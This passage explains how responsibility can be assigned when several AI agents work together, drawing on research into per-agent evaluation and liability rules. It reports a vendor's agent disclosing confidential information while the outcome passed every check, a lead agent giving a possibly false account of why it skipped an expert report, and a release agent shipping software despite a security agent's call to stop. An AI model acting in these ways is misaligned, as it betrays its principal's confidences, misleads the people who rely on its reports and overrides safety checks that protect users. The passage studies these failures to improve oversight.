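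An evaluator who checks only the finished work can miss an individual agent's error. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the final product's score depended heavily on which model led the job, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. In one negotiation, two companies' agents filed matching terms for a $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome, even though the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the original incident. The researchers recommend evaluating each agent separately against its own principal's instructions.

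People can also blame a supplier of information for the lead agent's mistake. One lead agent working on an antitrust case said it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent had the report, but the lead agent had never asked for it. A client who read only the final document would probably blame whoever was supposed to supply the report. An outsider could not tell whether the lead agent's statement was a mistake or a lie without records of what both agents had done.

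Responsibility should also depend on who could have prevented the harm. In a test of a software release, the security agent identified a malicious package and called for the release to stop, but the release agent shipped the software anyway. The security agent's owner had done its job. The fault lay with the release agent, or with whoever had not given the security agent the power to block a release.

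Tomašev and colleagues want stricter "liability firebreaks" for actions that are hard to undo. One such rule could halt a chain of delegation until a company accepts responsibility for everything further down the chain. A victim would then know which company to claim compensation from. That company would have to pay for its suppliers' mistakes as well as its own, and could recover the money only if its records showed which supplier was at fault.
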